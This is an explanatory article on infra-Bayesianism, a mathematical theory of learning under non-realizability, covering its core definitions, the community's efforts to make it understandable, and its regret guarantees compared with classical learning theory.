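# Is Infra-Bayesianism Tractable, Understandable and Relevant? How Researchers Have Judged It

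## What is infra-Bayesianism, and what problem was it built to solve?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents that cannot describe their whole world. A Bayesian agent, the standard model in the field, uses hypotheses that each assign a probability to everything it might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis may describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. The agent judges a course of action by the worst result the hypothesis allows.

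Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published the theory on the forum LessWrong on 26 August 2020, after five months of joint work. Their opening post was *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote the text. They started from imprecise probability, an older field that represents uncertain belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. In March 2021 Kosoy told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that the main novelty was connecting that field with the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results. The original posts are difficult, and Kosoy and Appel now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

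The theory belongs to a wider programme that Kosoy first described in 2018. Its goal, according to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, a researcher could model an AI system and prove, within the model, that the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its users want it to pursue. Any remaining doubt would be about the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses a birthday as a password. Kosoy complains that people often take the agenda and infra-Bayesianism for the same thing. In the 2023 list of open problems, infra-Bayesianism is one of three approaches to one problem, non-realizability.

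### Bayesian learners and realizability

In each turn of the standard model, an agent picks an action, its environment returns an observation, and the agent incurs some loss. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation, given the latest action and everything that happened before it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The agent tries to keep its losses small, though some passages use rewards instead of losses.

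A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of possible environments, its hypothesis class, and gives each one a prior probability. After every observation, it shifts probability towards the environments that made the observation likely. If the true environment is in the class and has a prior probability above zero, the setting is realizable. A theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities of what it will observe, as long as it keeps to its policy. If the true environment is missing from the class, the theorem doesn't apply, and the predictions may never settle on anything useful.

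Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the difference with a coin. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips it gives the next head a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

If the coin really is a biased coin, this number converges to the bias. If heads and tails strictly alternate instead, the learner settles on one half, which misses the pattern but is the best description its hypotheses permit. But suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the first three runs the learner has seen five heads in seven flips, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, just before eight tails in a row. At the end of every later run it again gives a probability of about two thirds to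 the side that just came up, right before a longer run of the other side. Each error takes longer to correct than the last, so more data never helps.

Kosoy and Gelb give two reasons to expect that a real agent will be in this position. First, the world is far more complex than the agent, while each of the agent's hypotheses must be simpler than the agent because it has to compute with all of them. Second, the world contains the agent, and an agent can't have a perfect model of itself. If it did, it could look up what the model predicts and do the opposite, which is a contradiction. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. It also affects agents that model one another. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy comes from some known set. A strategy good enough to do well against everything in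 the set may itself fall outside it, so a player facing that strategy has an opponent who matches none of the player's hypotheses.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether a learner needs to be able to simulate its hypotheses. The reader's example was an unknown function that assigns a number to every network of points and lines. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points with a line between every pair. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group with no lines between them. No known method computes either number efficiently for networks in general. But the learner can find out which hypothesis is true by submitting a single network of $n$ points with every possible line drawn in, because the answer is $n$ under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Kosoy accepted the example but called it mostly immaterial. Kosoy replied that, outside contrived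 cases, classes that are feasible to learn rarely contain hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe. Kosoy offers no proof of this judgement about realistic cases.

### Knowing part of the world

An agent that cannot describe the whole world may still know something definite about it. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern the agent could compute. The fact that the even bits are 0 is simple and useful to know, even though it implies nothing about the odd bits.

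A single probability distribution cannot express only the belief that the even bits are 0, because it must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, even if the agent believes nothing about them. Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in which the even bits are 0. Kosoy answered that the average is itself a single distribution, with concrete predictions about the odd bits, and that any distribution the agent can work with is simple enough for the agent to compute. In Kosoy's words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

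The infra-Bayesian alternative is to keep the whole set and never average it:

$$\{P : P(\text{bit } 2k = 0) = 1 \text{ for every } k\}.$$

This set contains every distribution in which the even bits are always 0, whatever the probabilities of the odd bits. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the odd bits, meaning it assigns them no probabilities.

These sets of probability distributions are called credal sets, and they must be nonempty, closed and convex. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and black balls and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red, the probability of drawing red can be anything from 0 to 0.25. Convexity means that a weighted average of two members is also a member. Someone who cannot rule out either of two distributions, and has no view on which is likelier, cannot rule out a mixture of them either.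 Closedness means that the set includes its boundary, so there is a worst member rather than an endless series of worse ones. A credal set with one member is an ordinary probability distribution, so Bayesian hypotheses are a special case.

### Laws, Murphy and regret

The bit sequence takes no notice of what the agent does. For an agent that acts, a hypothesis has to connect actions with what may follow. Such a hypothesis is a law (the 2020 posts use the term "belief function"). Given a policy $\pi$, a law $\Lambda$ returns a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over the histories that may result. To evaluate the policy, the agent imagines an adversary called Murphy, who knows the policy in full and picks whichever distribution in the set is worst. If $L$ is the total loss, the worst-case expected loss is

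$$\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[L] = \max_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[L].$$

For example, an agent chooses between actions X and Y and then sees observation 1, 2 or 3. Observation 1 carries a loss of 1 and the others carry none. Under the law, the probability of observation 1 after X is between 17% and 31%, and observations 2 and 3 are equally likely after Y. If the agent takes X, the worst Murphy can do is set the probability of observation 1 to 31%, for an expected loss of 0.31. If the agent takes Y, Murphy can satisfy the law by giving observations 2 and 3 a probability of zero each, which makes observation 1 certain. The loss is then 1, so the agent takes X.

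A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the possible probabilities of observation 1 after Y would expect a loss of 0.5 from Y, and would also take X. If the range for X were 55% to 60%, the Bayesian would switch to Y, but the infra-Bayesian would stay with X because its worst-case expected loss of 0.6 is still lower than Y's, which is 1.

Over many turns, Murphy can also plan ahead. Because Murphy knows how the agent learns, it may benefit from treating the agent gently for a while, letting it draw the wrong lesson, and doing more damage later. A good policy has to withstand this strategy too.

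So far the agent knows which law holds. A learner does not, and its regret measures what this ignorance costs:

$$R(\pi, \Lambda, L) = \mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[L] - \min_{\pi^*} \mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi^*)}[L].$$

The second term is the loss of the best policy for someone who knows the law but not what Murphy will do within it. In the example, always taking Y has a regret of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 per turn. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), describes the same comparison as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with the value of the game as the benchmark. (A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a problem in which each turn's outcome depends only on that turn's action.) If outcomes are better than the ones Murphy would choose, the agent does better than its guarantee.

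Learning takes time, so a fair test has to give the agent plenty of it. The usual device is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which determines how much later turns count. If $\ell_t$ is the loss in turn $t$, the total is

$$L_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \ell_t.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent's horizon grows, and a mistake in any fixed number of early turns counts for less and less. A class of laws $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor, such that

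$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} R(\pi_\gamma, \Lambda, L_\gamma) = 0 \quad \text{for every } \Lambda \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Kosoy and Pathak instead use rewards, summed over $T$ rounds without discounting. Regret is then $T$ times the best worst-case reward per round, minus the learner's expected total reward. Learning means that regret grows more slowly than $T$.

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold an ordinary prior over laws, just as a Bayesian agent holds one over environments. One law might be that the even-numbered bits are all 0, and another that they are the binary digits of pi. This relaxes the realizability assumption, because the true environment no longer has to be one of the agent's hypotheses, but it must still obey at least one law in the prior. Every environment obeys the law "anything may happen", but that law excludes nothing, so the guarantees are useful only if the prior also includes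 informative laws that the true environment obeys.

### Traps

Some classes are impossible to learn, with or without Murphy. Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) gives an example from Marcus Hutter in which an agent's first move is left or right. In one environment, left leads to heaven, where the loss is 0 on every turn forever, and right leads to hell, where it is 1. A second environment swaps the two directions. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in until it has moved, and it cannot undo the move.

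If the agent goes left with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ in the first environment and $p$ in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, however long the horizon. No family of policies can bring both to zero, so the class is not learnable. The wrong first move is a trap, an action whose harm cannot be undone. Since every ordinary environment is also a law, infra-Bayesianism has the same problem. Kosoy treats traps as a separate problem within the learning-theoretic agenda, and results about learnability generally assume there are no traps.

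### Updating beliefs

Credal sets are enough for an agent that fixes its whole policy in advance, but not for one that revises its beliefs along the way and wants its later choices to agree with its original plan. Appel and Kosoy show why with an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says; if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

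Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" regardless. That plan is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it is worth at least 0.5 in either. Naming the true side is worth 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent only conditions each environment on that fact, either answer could earn 0, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". To fix this, the agent also remembers what its plan would have earned had the coin landed tails, weighted by the chance of tails: 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With those amounts added back, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5, as before the flip.

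The theory therefore attaches a running constant to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the resulting object as a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda$ a weight and $b$ the constant. Its value for a reward function $f$ is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

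When an observation rules out part of the future, the agent moves the expected reward from that part into $b$. An infradistribution is, roughly, a set of such pairs, rescaled so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1. The agent values a policy at the lowest value that any pair in the set gives it. A credal set is an infradistribution in which every weight is 1 and every constant is 0.

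### Two meanings of "tractable"

People who discuss the theory use "tractable" in two senses. In 2020 Appel and Kosoy called their subject an "unusually tractable vein of research", meaning that researchers could expect to make progress on it. In computer science, a calculation is tractable if a machine can finish it in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak use this second sense, and distinguish it from whether learning is possible at all. They call a problem statistically efficient if some learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, even if that learner needs an enormous amount of computation to choose each action. A computationally efficient learner must also choose its actions in time polynomial in $T$ and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret must stay below a polynomial in that length times $T^{1-\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha$ above zero. A proof that no efficient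 algorithm exists would be progress in the first sense, even though it would show that the problem is intractable in the second.

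## Why do readers find it so hard to follow, and have attempts to explain it worked?

Appel and Kosoy warned in 2020 that their posts had a "math textbook issue". Each concept builds on earlier ones, so nobody could read the sequence in one sitting. They invited readers to a group read-through on a chat server, where people could ask questions.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who published a guide to the sequence in January 2021, found the posts "really dense". Shimi thought Appel and Kosoy were good at giving intuitions, but attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links to earlier research that the posts mention quickly or leave implicit. Shimi often had to consult Wikipedia to follow the measure theory and functional analysis, and was not sure of having understood every result.

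Other readers gave up on the existing explanations. In March 2022 Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain the theory better. Demski works on agent foundations and considered the theory very promising, but knew several people who had "bounced off" the write-ups and was tempted to call this "a near-universal experience". Demski had worked carefully through the first three posts and reviewed the notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the concepts confidently. One commenter with a background in mathematics had also given up, and couldn't tell, without already knowing the theory, whether it was worth learning. Another commenter still didn't know what an inframeasure was "in words". Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to category theorists and described frameworks of this kind as accessible to only a small number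 of people.

Mathematical training alone does not make the theory easy to follow. David Matolcsi, who came from pure mathematics, spent three and a half months on it in a fellowship mentored by Kosoy. In February 2023 Matolcsi reported still being far from understanding it in detail, and said that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the original sequence. As part of a wider criticism of the theory, Matolcsi advised newcomers to try their own ideas on the same problems before spending months on the details.

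Because the theory has so few expert readers, some opinions about it come from people who could not check it. In LessWrong's retrospective review of 2020 posts, one reviewer named the sequence as a favourite in agent foundations "without actually understanding it".

### What the 2020 posts ask of a reader

According to Demski, the mathematics involved is mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. The material is also long. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index lists reading times of 14 minutes for the introduction and 29 and 39 minutes for the two posts that set out the theory. Five posts of proofs, published alongside them, add another 153 minutes, even at the speed of ordinary prose.

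The theory builds its central objects in stages. If only $n$ outcomes are possible, a probability distribution is a list of $n$ nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. When an observation rules out some outcomes, a Bayesian deletes their numbers and scales up the rest until they add up to 1 again. Doing this separately to every distribution in a set would lose information. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%, the two would look equally credible after scaling. Appel and Kosoy therefore leave the totals at 0.9 and 0.1. A list of nonnegative numbers that need not add up to 1 is called a measure.

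The next concept is the offset, a constant $b$ that stores reward from ruled-out outcomes. A measure with an offset is an affine measure, or a-measure. An sa-measure also allows some of the numbers in the measure to be negative, as long as the offset is at least as large as the combined size of the negative numbers. This condition ensures that rewards between 0 and 1 never produce a negative value. Appel and Kosoy compare the negative numbers to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in final results.

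An infradistribution $B$ is a set of sa-measures that meets several further conditions. One aim of the definition is that two sets should count as the same hypothesis if they never differ in any way that matters to the agent. The value of a reward function $f$ is the worst that any member of the set allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_B[f] = \min_{(m,b)\in B}\left(\sum_x m(x)f(x) + b\right).$$

Shimi pointed out that this is linear algebra when there are finitely many outcomes. Each sa-measure is a point with $n+1$ coordinates, and its value is a dot product. But an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, and much of the heavier mathematics is needed to deal with them.

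The offset is the hardest part to get used to. In Bayesian updating, new beliefs depend only on the old beliefs and the observation. In infra-Bayesian updating, they also depend on what the agent wants and what it would have done if it had observed something else.

In the example of the agent that sees a coin land and then names a side, the agent had planned to say "tails" on tails, and "tails" was also the right answer after heads. The right answer after heads changes if the agent had instead planned, unwisely, to say "heads" on tails. The first environment rewards the agent only for naming the side that came up, so it would have given no reward on tails, and its offset falls from 0.5 to 0. The second environment's offset stays at 0.25. After heads, saying "tails" no longer guarantees anything, because the agent would get no reward in the first environment whichever way the coin landed.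 Saying "heads" still guarantees 0.25. The right answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent planned to do on tails, even though the observation and the environments are the same.

Even someone who knows the theory well can forget the reasoning behind it. A commenter explaining the theory under Demski's advertisement wrote that an agent can't simply update every distribution in the set, but had forgotten why. Kosoy explained in a reply that an agent planning for every contingency in advance would behave differently from one that updated and then acted.

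### How much of the machinery is necessary?

The same commenter thought that the theory needed a good update rule to give its guarantees. Kosoy was not sure, and replied that good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in 1993, stated in terms of how an agent ranks its possible actions, without measures or offsets. Kosoy also did not know how general infradistributions needed to be. Early work on learning algorithms pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets, but infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world, seemed to work better with a different class that goes beyond credal sets.

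This suggests that readers who mainly want to know what an infra-Bayesian agent can learn could skip the hardest part of the 2020 posts, because regret and learnability are about whole policies chosen in advance.

Appel also came to think that the first presentation had been harder than necessary. In a later review of the 2020 introduction, Appel reported being able to explain many of the follow-up posts better from scratch. One example was the "Nirvana trick", which handles problems where someone predicts the agent's choice. The trick is to imagine that the agent gets an enormous reward whenever the prediction is wrong. Appel said it had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to a direct consequence of the mathematics in its most elegant form.

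### Exercises, essays and videos

Appel's own plan for explaining the theory was a "living textbook" that would change with it. When someone asked for a public version, Appel recommended a set of exercises instead, saying that people learn more from solving problems than from "slogging through the old posts". The exercises were not yet public either, because Appel needed someone to work through all of them to find out how difficult they were.

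In September 2022 Appel released the first sheet as *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, after Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen had added definitions, commentary and sketches of proofs. An early problem is to show that a concave curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines above it. This is a small version of the theory, with only one possible outcome. If that outcome has reward $x$, a measure of weight $m$ and its offset $b$ give the value $mx+b$. This is a straight line with slope $m$ and height $b$ at zero, and Murphy picks the lowest such line at each point.

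The sheet then builds to the Fundamental Theorem of Inframeasures, which connects two descriptions of the same object, one as a set of measures with offsets and the other as a rule that assigns every reward function its guaranteed value. One reader who reached the end was pleased to see worst-case choice emerge from the algebra. Another warned that people who had never learned to write proofs might get stuck or wrongly think they had proved something. Appel admitted this first sheet was some distance from much of the later work and said more were coming, but LessWrong's index lists no second part.

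Parker and Garrod released a series of eleven videos later that month. They had spent about 400 hours between them learning the theory, mostly by working through the exercises, and then about 320 hours making the videos. The first four cover only background topics, such as Bayesianism and reinforcement learning. The series is for people who want an overview, and Parker and Garrod hoped it would also prepare more ambitious viewers for the exercises and the original posts.

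Shorter explanations also appeared. One commenter recalled that Kosoy's 2021 interview on AXRP was probably the first treatment of the subject they had not given up on. A blogger called Jan, whose principle was "If you can't explain it, you don't understand it," published *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* in May 2022. It motivates part of the theory with pictures and high-school mathematics.

Demski had a more ambitious plan, which was to find someone who could fully understand the mathematics, re-explain the theory from the ground up, and help with the textbook and exercises. Commenters suggested a wiki, a page of frequently asked questions, and a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave up some generality. Someone later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire who produced anything, and the entire reply was "Yes".

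### Infra-Bayesianism as a game

In March 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a prize in *$500 Bounty/Contest* for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He suspected that infra-Bayesianism was simpler than it looked, and that Appel and Kosoy had rederived a lot of game theory in needlessly abstract terms without saying so.

Wentworth sketched the translation. An infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that believes it is playing against an adversary, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ and the adversary chooses an environment $e$ from a set $B$. If $U$ is the agent's reward, the agent wants the policy that achieves

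$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{e\in B}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

The set is convex because the adversary can randomize. It can toss a weighted coin to choose between any two environments available to it, and the agent then faces a mixture of the two.

Much of the theory fits this description. According to one commenter, Kosoy said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and had a result about the equivalence. Kosoy has also noted that a 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues on such games can be read as a result about infra-Bayesian decision processes. The game even makes the offset easier to understand. Murphy must choose an environment before the coin lands and cannot switch afterwards. Once the coin has come up heads, the offset records what Murphy's choice would have given the agent on tails. The complaint that Appel and Kosoy hid the game is somewhat unfair, since they introduce Murphy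 as an adversary in their first post.

The comparison with a game fits less well when the agent randomizes. In a textbook game, the agent's opponent cannot predict the result. Appel and Kosoy's agent has no private source of randomness. It can use a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment and may be biased or insecure. Suppose the agent picks heads or tails, and Murphy wins by picking the same side. The agent wins half the time if it can flip a fair coin in secret, but always loses if Murphy can foresee its choice.

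Wentworth's sketch also leaves out learning. An agent with a prior over several laws does not know which game it is playing. In the simplest case, Appel's formula for the value of its choice is

$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\,\psi_i(f),$$

where $\zeta(i)$ is the prior probability of hypothesis $i$ and $\psi_i(f)$ is the worst-case value under that hypothesis. It is still possible to describe this as a single game, in which chance picks the hypothesis and Murphy sees it but the agent does not. But the central question for a learner is how much this ignorance costs over time, and a description of the game doesn't answer it.

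Other people added 980 dollars to Wentworth's original 500. One contributor later heard from someone who had looked closely at the theory that it might not be very insightful, and now expected it to amount to game theory. No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. In May 2023 Wentworth paid 75% of the money, 1,110 dollars, to Matolcsi for an essay without mathematics. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation so far, and felt able to understand roughly what the theory does and why. But Matolcsi had not connected the concepts to the mathematics, which was a large part of what Wentworth had wanted.

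A writer called Lorxus tried to make that connection in August 2023, with a 28-page account that replaced much of the original notation. Lorxus blamed the difficulty of the 2020 posts on unclear notation, philosophical tangles and increasingly dense mathematics. The new account still required some topology and measure theory. One reader who knew neither subject couldn't follow either version, and asked whether there was a way to start without first learning whole fields of mathematics.

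In the same discussion, a reader managed to explain the basic idea with a bet on the weather. Someone might be at least 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident that it won't, with no view on whether the chance of rain is 15% or 20%. They would bet on rain at odds of 9 to 1 and against rain at odds of 1 to 3, but would take neither side at odds in between. In the theory's terms, their belief is a credal set in which the probability of rain runs from 10% to 25%. Someone else urged Lorxus to write a version in the plainest possible words, but Lorxus doubted that writing one still made sense, because the theory's foundations had changed so much in the meantime.

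### Lectures, a course and Gelb's series

Kosoy published video lectures on the whole learning-theoretic agenda in October 2024, and an online course in learning theory followed in January 2025. Courses like this address a different problem, which is that readers who don't know concepts such as regret and hypothesis classes will struggle with infra-Bayesianism however well it is explained.

The most thorough attempt so far is *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Gelb published in five parts between May and December 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, commissioned the work, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group.

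Gelb begins with an example that needs no advanced mathematics. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks one of them, and the other player may bet on the answer, winning 1.10 dollars if right and losing 1 dollar if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on which answer is correct. He therefore expects to be right half the time and to gain 5 cents a round on average. But Omega can predict Bob's bets and chooses a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both questions, which has a probability of 1/4, so his real average is

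$$\tfrac14(1.10) - \tfrac34(1) = -0.475.$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has the same beliefs about the answers but assigns no probabilities to how Omega chooses between the questions. Her credal set includes the case in which Omega always chooses the question that is worse for her. Every bet therefore has a negative worst-case value, so she declines to play. Bob could also avoid the loss, but Gelb argues that he would have to give up his assumption about cause and effect.

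The second part covers ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and traps. The third replaces environments with laws, and the fourth covers decision processes and their connection to games. Gelb uses only credal sets until the fifth part, where problems involving predictors require something more general. By LessWrong's estimates, the five parts take 79 minutes to read, almost the same as the 82 minutes for the first three posts of 2020. Gelb's proofs take 24 minutes, compared with 153 for the 2020 proofs, partly because Gelb leaves out the more general theory.

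One reader called the first part the best explanation they had seen, and a comment on Kosoy's LessWrong page linked to it in April 2026. The discussion under the third part is more informative, because readers there object to particular definitions. One spotted a mistake in the description of the space of policies, which was then acknowledged. Another found the definition of regret complicated because it seemed to have three layers: a prior that gives probabilities to laws, laws that assign no probabilities to their members, and members that are themselves probability distributions. This reader asked why an agent that refuses to assign probabilities within a law should assign them to the laws.

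The reply was that the agent's hypothesis class probably contains a law that describes the true environment in less detail, and that a prior over such laws makes sense. The outer layer is also optional. Kosoy's papers omit it and prove bounds that hold for every law in a class.

Appel and Kosoy recommend Gelb's series to newcomers and describe their own 2020 sequence as written in obsolete notation and not designed for teaching. But some results appear only in the 2020 sequence, so researchers who need them still have to learn the old notation.

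## What does it guarantee that other theories of learning do not?

The main claim for infra-Bayesianism is that if the environment obeys one of the laws in the agent's class, then over a long enough life the agent will do nearly as well as if it had known that law from the start. In a later review of the 2020 sequence, Appel described laws as properties that reality may have. For every property in the class that the true environment has, a successful learner gets at least the expected reward that knowing the property would guarantee.

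Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a formal version for laws that constrain each observation according to the latest action. An environment $\theta$ obeys such a law $\Lambda$ if, whatever has happened so far, its distribution for the next observation after action $a$ belongs to the set $\Lambda(a)$. The environment may use a different member of the set on every turn, and may react to anything the agent has done. The value of a law is the best reward per turn that an agent can guarantee by knowing it:

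$$V(\Lambda) = \max_a \min_{P\in\Lambda(a)} \mathbb{E}_P[r].$$

Suppose a learner's regret over $T$ turns is at most $R(T)$ for every law in its class $\mathcal{H}$. Then its average expected reward in the environment $\theta$ is at least

$$\max_{\Lambda\in\mathcal{H}:\ \theta \text{ obeys } \Lambda} V(\Lambda) \;-\; \frac{R(T)}{T}.$$

If $R(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, the second term shrinks to zero. The first term is a maximum because an environment usually obeys several laws at once. If one law guarantees 0.4 per turn and another guarantees 0.7, the agent ends up with about 0.7 or more per turn, without being told which laws hold. An agent that plans for the worst case can therefore still benefit from a favorable environment, if some law in its class describes what makes that environment favorable.

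Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well. But people may react to how the robot has treated them in ways that are hard to predict. A law can describe the objects without specifying how the people will behave.

A proof that Matolcsi wrote out in 2023 shows why the environment itself need not be one of the agent's hypotheses. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, but keeps trying the others, less and less often. Suppose the environment obeys a law under which action X has an expected loss of at most 0.3. In the long run, X's average loss will be at most about 0.3. If the agent's usual action does worse than that, that action's average loss rises above X's, and the agent switches. The argument does not require the environment to repeat itself or follow any other pattern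 beyond the law.

Kosoy has also claimed that this form of guarantee is very general. The claim concerns a list of increasingly strong requirements, each of which sets a minimum expected reward for each possible environment. According to Kosoy, under mild assumptions, meeting the strongest achievable requirement on such a list amounts to planning for a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Kosoy mentioned this theorem in a discussion of the 2021 AXRP interview and had not published it at the time.

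### How a classical learner fails on 010101...

To assess these guarantees, Matolcsi compared them with those of ordinary learning theory. In the first test, an agent chooses between action X, which gives a loss of 0, and action Y, which gives a loss of 1. It then observes a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its loss, so it should always choose X.

The agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, with fixed probabilities for the observations after each action. One strange policy is to choose Y for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to choose X forever after the first break in the pattern.

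By the usual standard this policy is excellent. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern survives $k$ turns with probability $1/2^k$, so the expected regret is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^k}{2^k} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma/2},$$

which goes to zero as the agent's horizon grows. No other bandit makes much difference, since the expected number of turns spent on Y is never more than about 2.2. But if the environment really does alternate between 0 and 1, the agent chooses Y forever and loses 1 on every turn.

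Matolcsi described a looser version of the policy that tolerates about $\sqrt{n}$ departures from the pattern in $n$ turns, but a bandit is still very unlikely to stay within that limit for long.

A richer class of hypotheses helps with this sequence. Suppose the agent also considers environments with finitely many hidden states. One of them alternates between 0 and 1, so low regret now rules out the bad policy. But the agent could have the same weakness for another sequence, such as one with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 everywhere else. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 10 is square-free but 12 is not.) No finite-state environment generates this sequence exactly, and all of them make a long stretch of it extremely unlikely. Yet it is simple, and a real environment could easily produce it.

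Matolcsi found these policies somewhat contrived and wondered why training would produce one. Still, they show that low regret within a class of hypotheses guarantees nothing outside it. An agent that follows the best policy for its prior, instead of just one with low regret, is safer. If its actions cannot affect its observations under any of its hypotheses, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability, the agent never chooses an action when another is better whatever it observes. It would therefore never choose Y. But computing the best policy is usually infeasible, and the argument fails if the agent suspects that its actions influence what it observes.

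### The same test for an infra-Bayesian learner

An infra-Bayesian learner passes the first test even if it knows almost nothing. Suppose its class includes the law "anything may happen". Under this law, Murphy could alternate between 0 and 1 and make the strange policy lose 1 on every turn, while an agent that always chose X would lose nothing. The strange policy therefore has high regret, so a successful learner can't follow it.

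In Matolcsi's harder test, the observations also affect the agent's loss. Every 1 adds 10 to the loss, every 0 adds nothing, and choosing Y still adds 1. The agent's actions don't affect the observations. Each law in the class sets only a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$ for the probability of a 1, and these limits are the same on every turn.

If $b$ is at most 0.99, Murphy can keep the pattern going for $2n$ turns with probability at most $0.99^n$. The agent therefore chooses Y at most 200 times on average, which hardly matters over a long life.

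If $b$ is above 0.99, Murphy may be able to keep the pattern going but has no reason to. The agent loses 5 a turn on average when the observations alternate, or 6 including the loss from Y, but Murphy can make it lose at least 9.9 a turn by showing a 1 as often as possible. The strange policy's regret therefore tends to zero under every law in the class. But if the observations do alternate, the policy loses 6 a turn forever when it could lose only 5.

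This does not contradict the guarantee. The alternating sequence obeys only one law in the class, the one that allows anything, and that law guarantees only that the agent loses no more than 10 a turn. The agent needs a more informative law, such as "every other bit is 0". Under this law, an agent that always chooses X loses at most 5 a turn, which happens when Murphy shows a 1 in all the remaining places. Murphy can make the strange policy lose 6 by alternating, so that policy no longer has low regret.

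### The square-free sequence

A law can be useful without describing a sequence completely, as the square-free sequence shows. About 60.8% of its positions are 1s (the exact proportion is $6/\pi^2$). The agent loses 6.08 a turn because of these 1s, while an agent that always chose Y would lose 7.08.

Every multiple of 4 or 9 has a square factor, so the sequence obeys the law "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and the rest may be anything". This leaves two thirds of the positions open. If the agent always chooses X, the most Murphy can make it lose is 6.67 a turn, by showing a 1 in every open position. The agent would lose more, 7.08 a turn, if the square-free sequence tricked it into choosing Y forever, so Murphy would rather produce that sequence. A policy that can be tricked this way has a regret of at least 0.41 a turn under this law, so a successful learner can't have this weakness.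 The law "every fourth bit is 0" would not have been enough to show this, because Murphy could then make an agent that always chooses X lose 7.5 a turn, which is more than 7.08.

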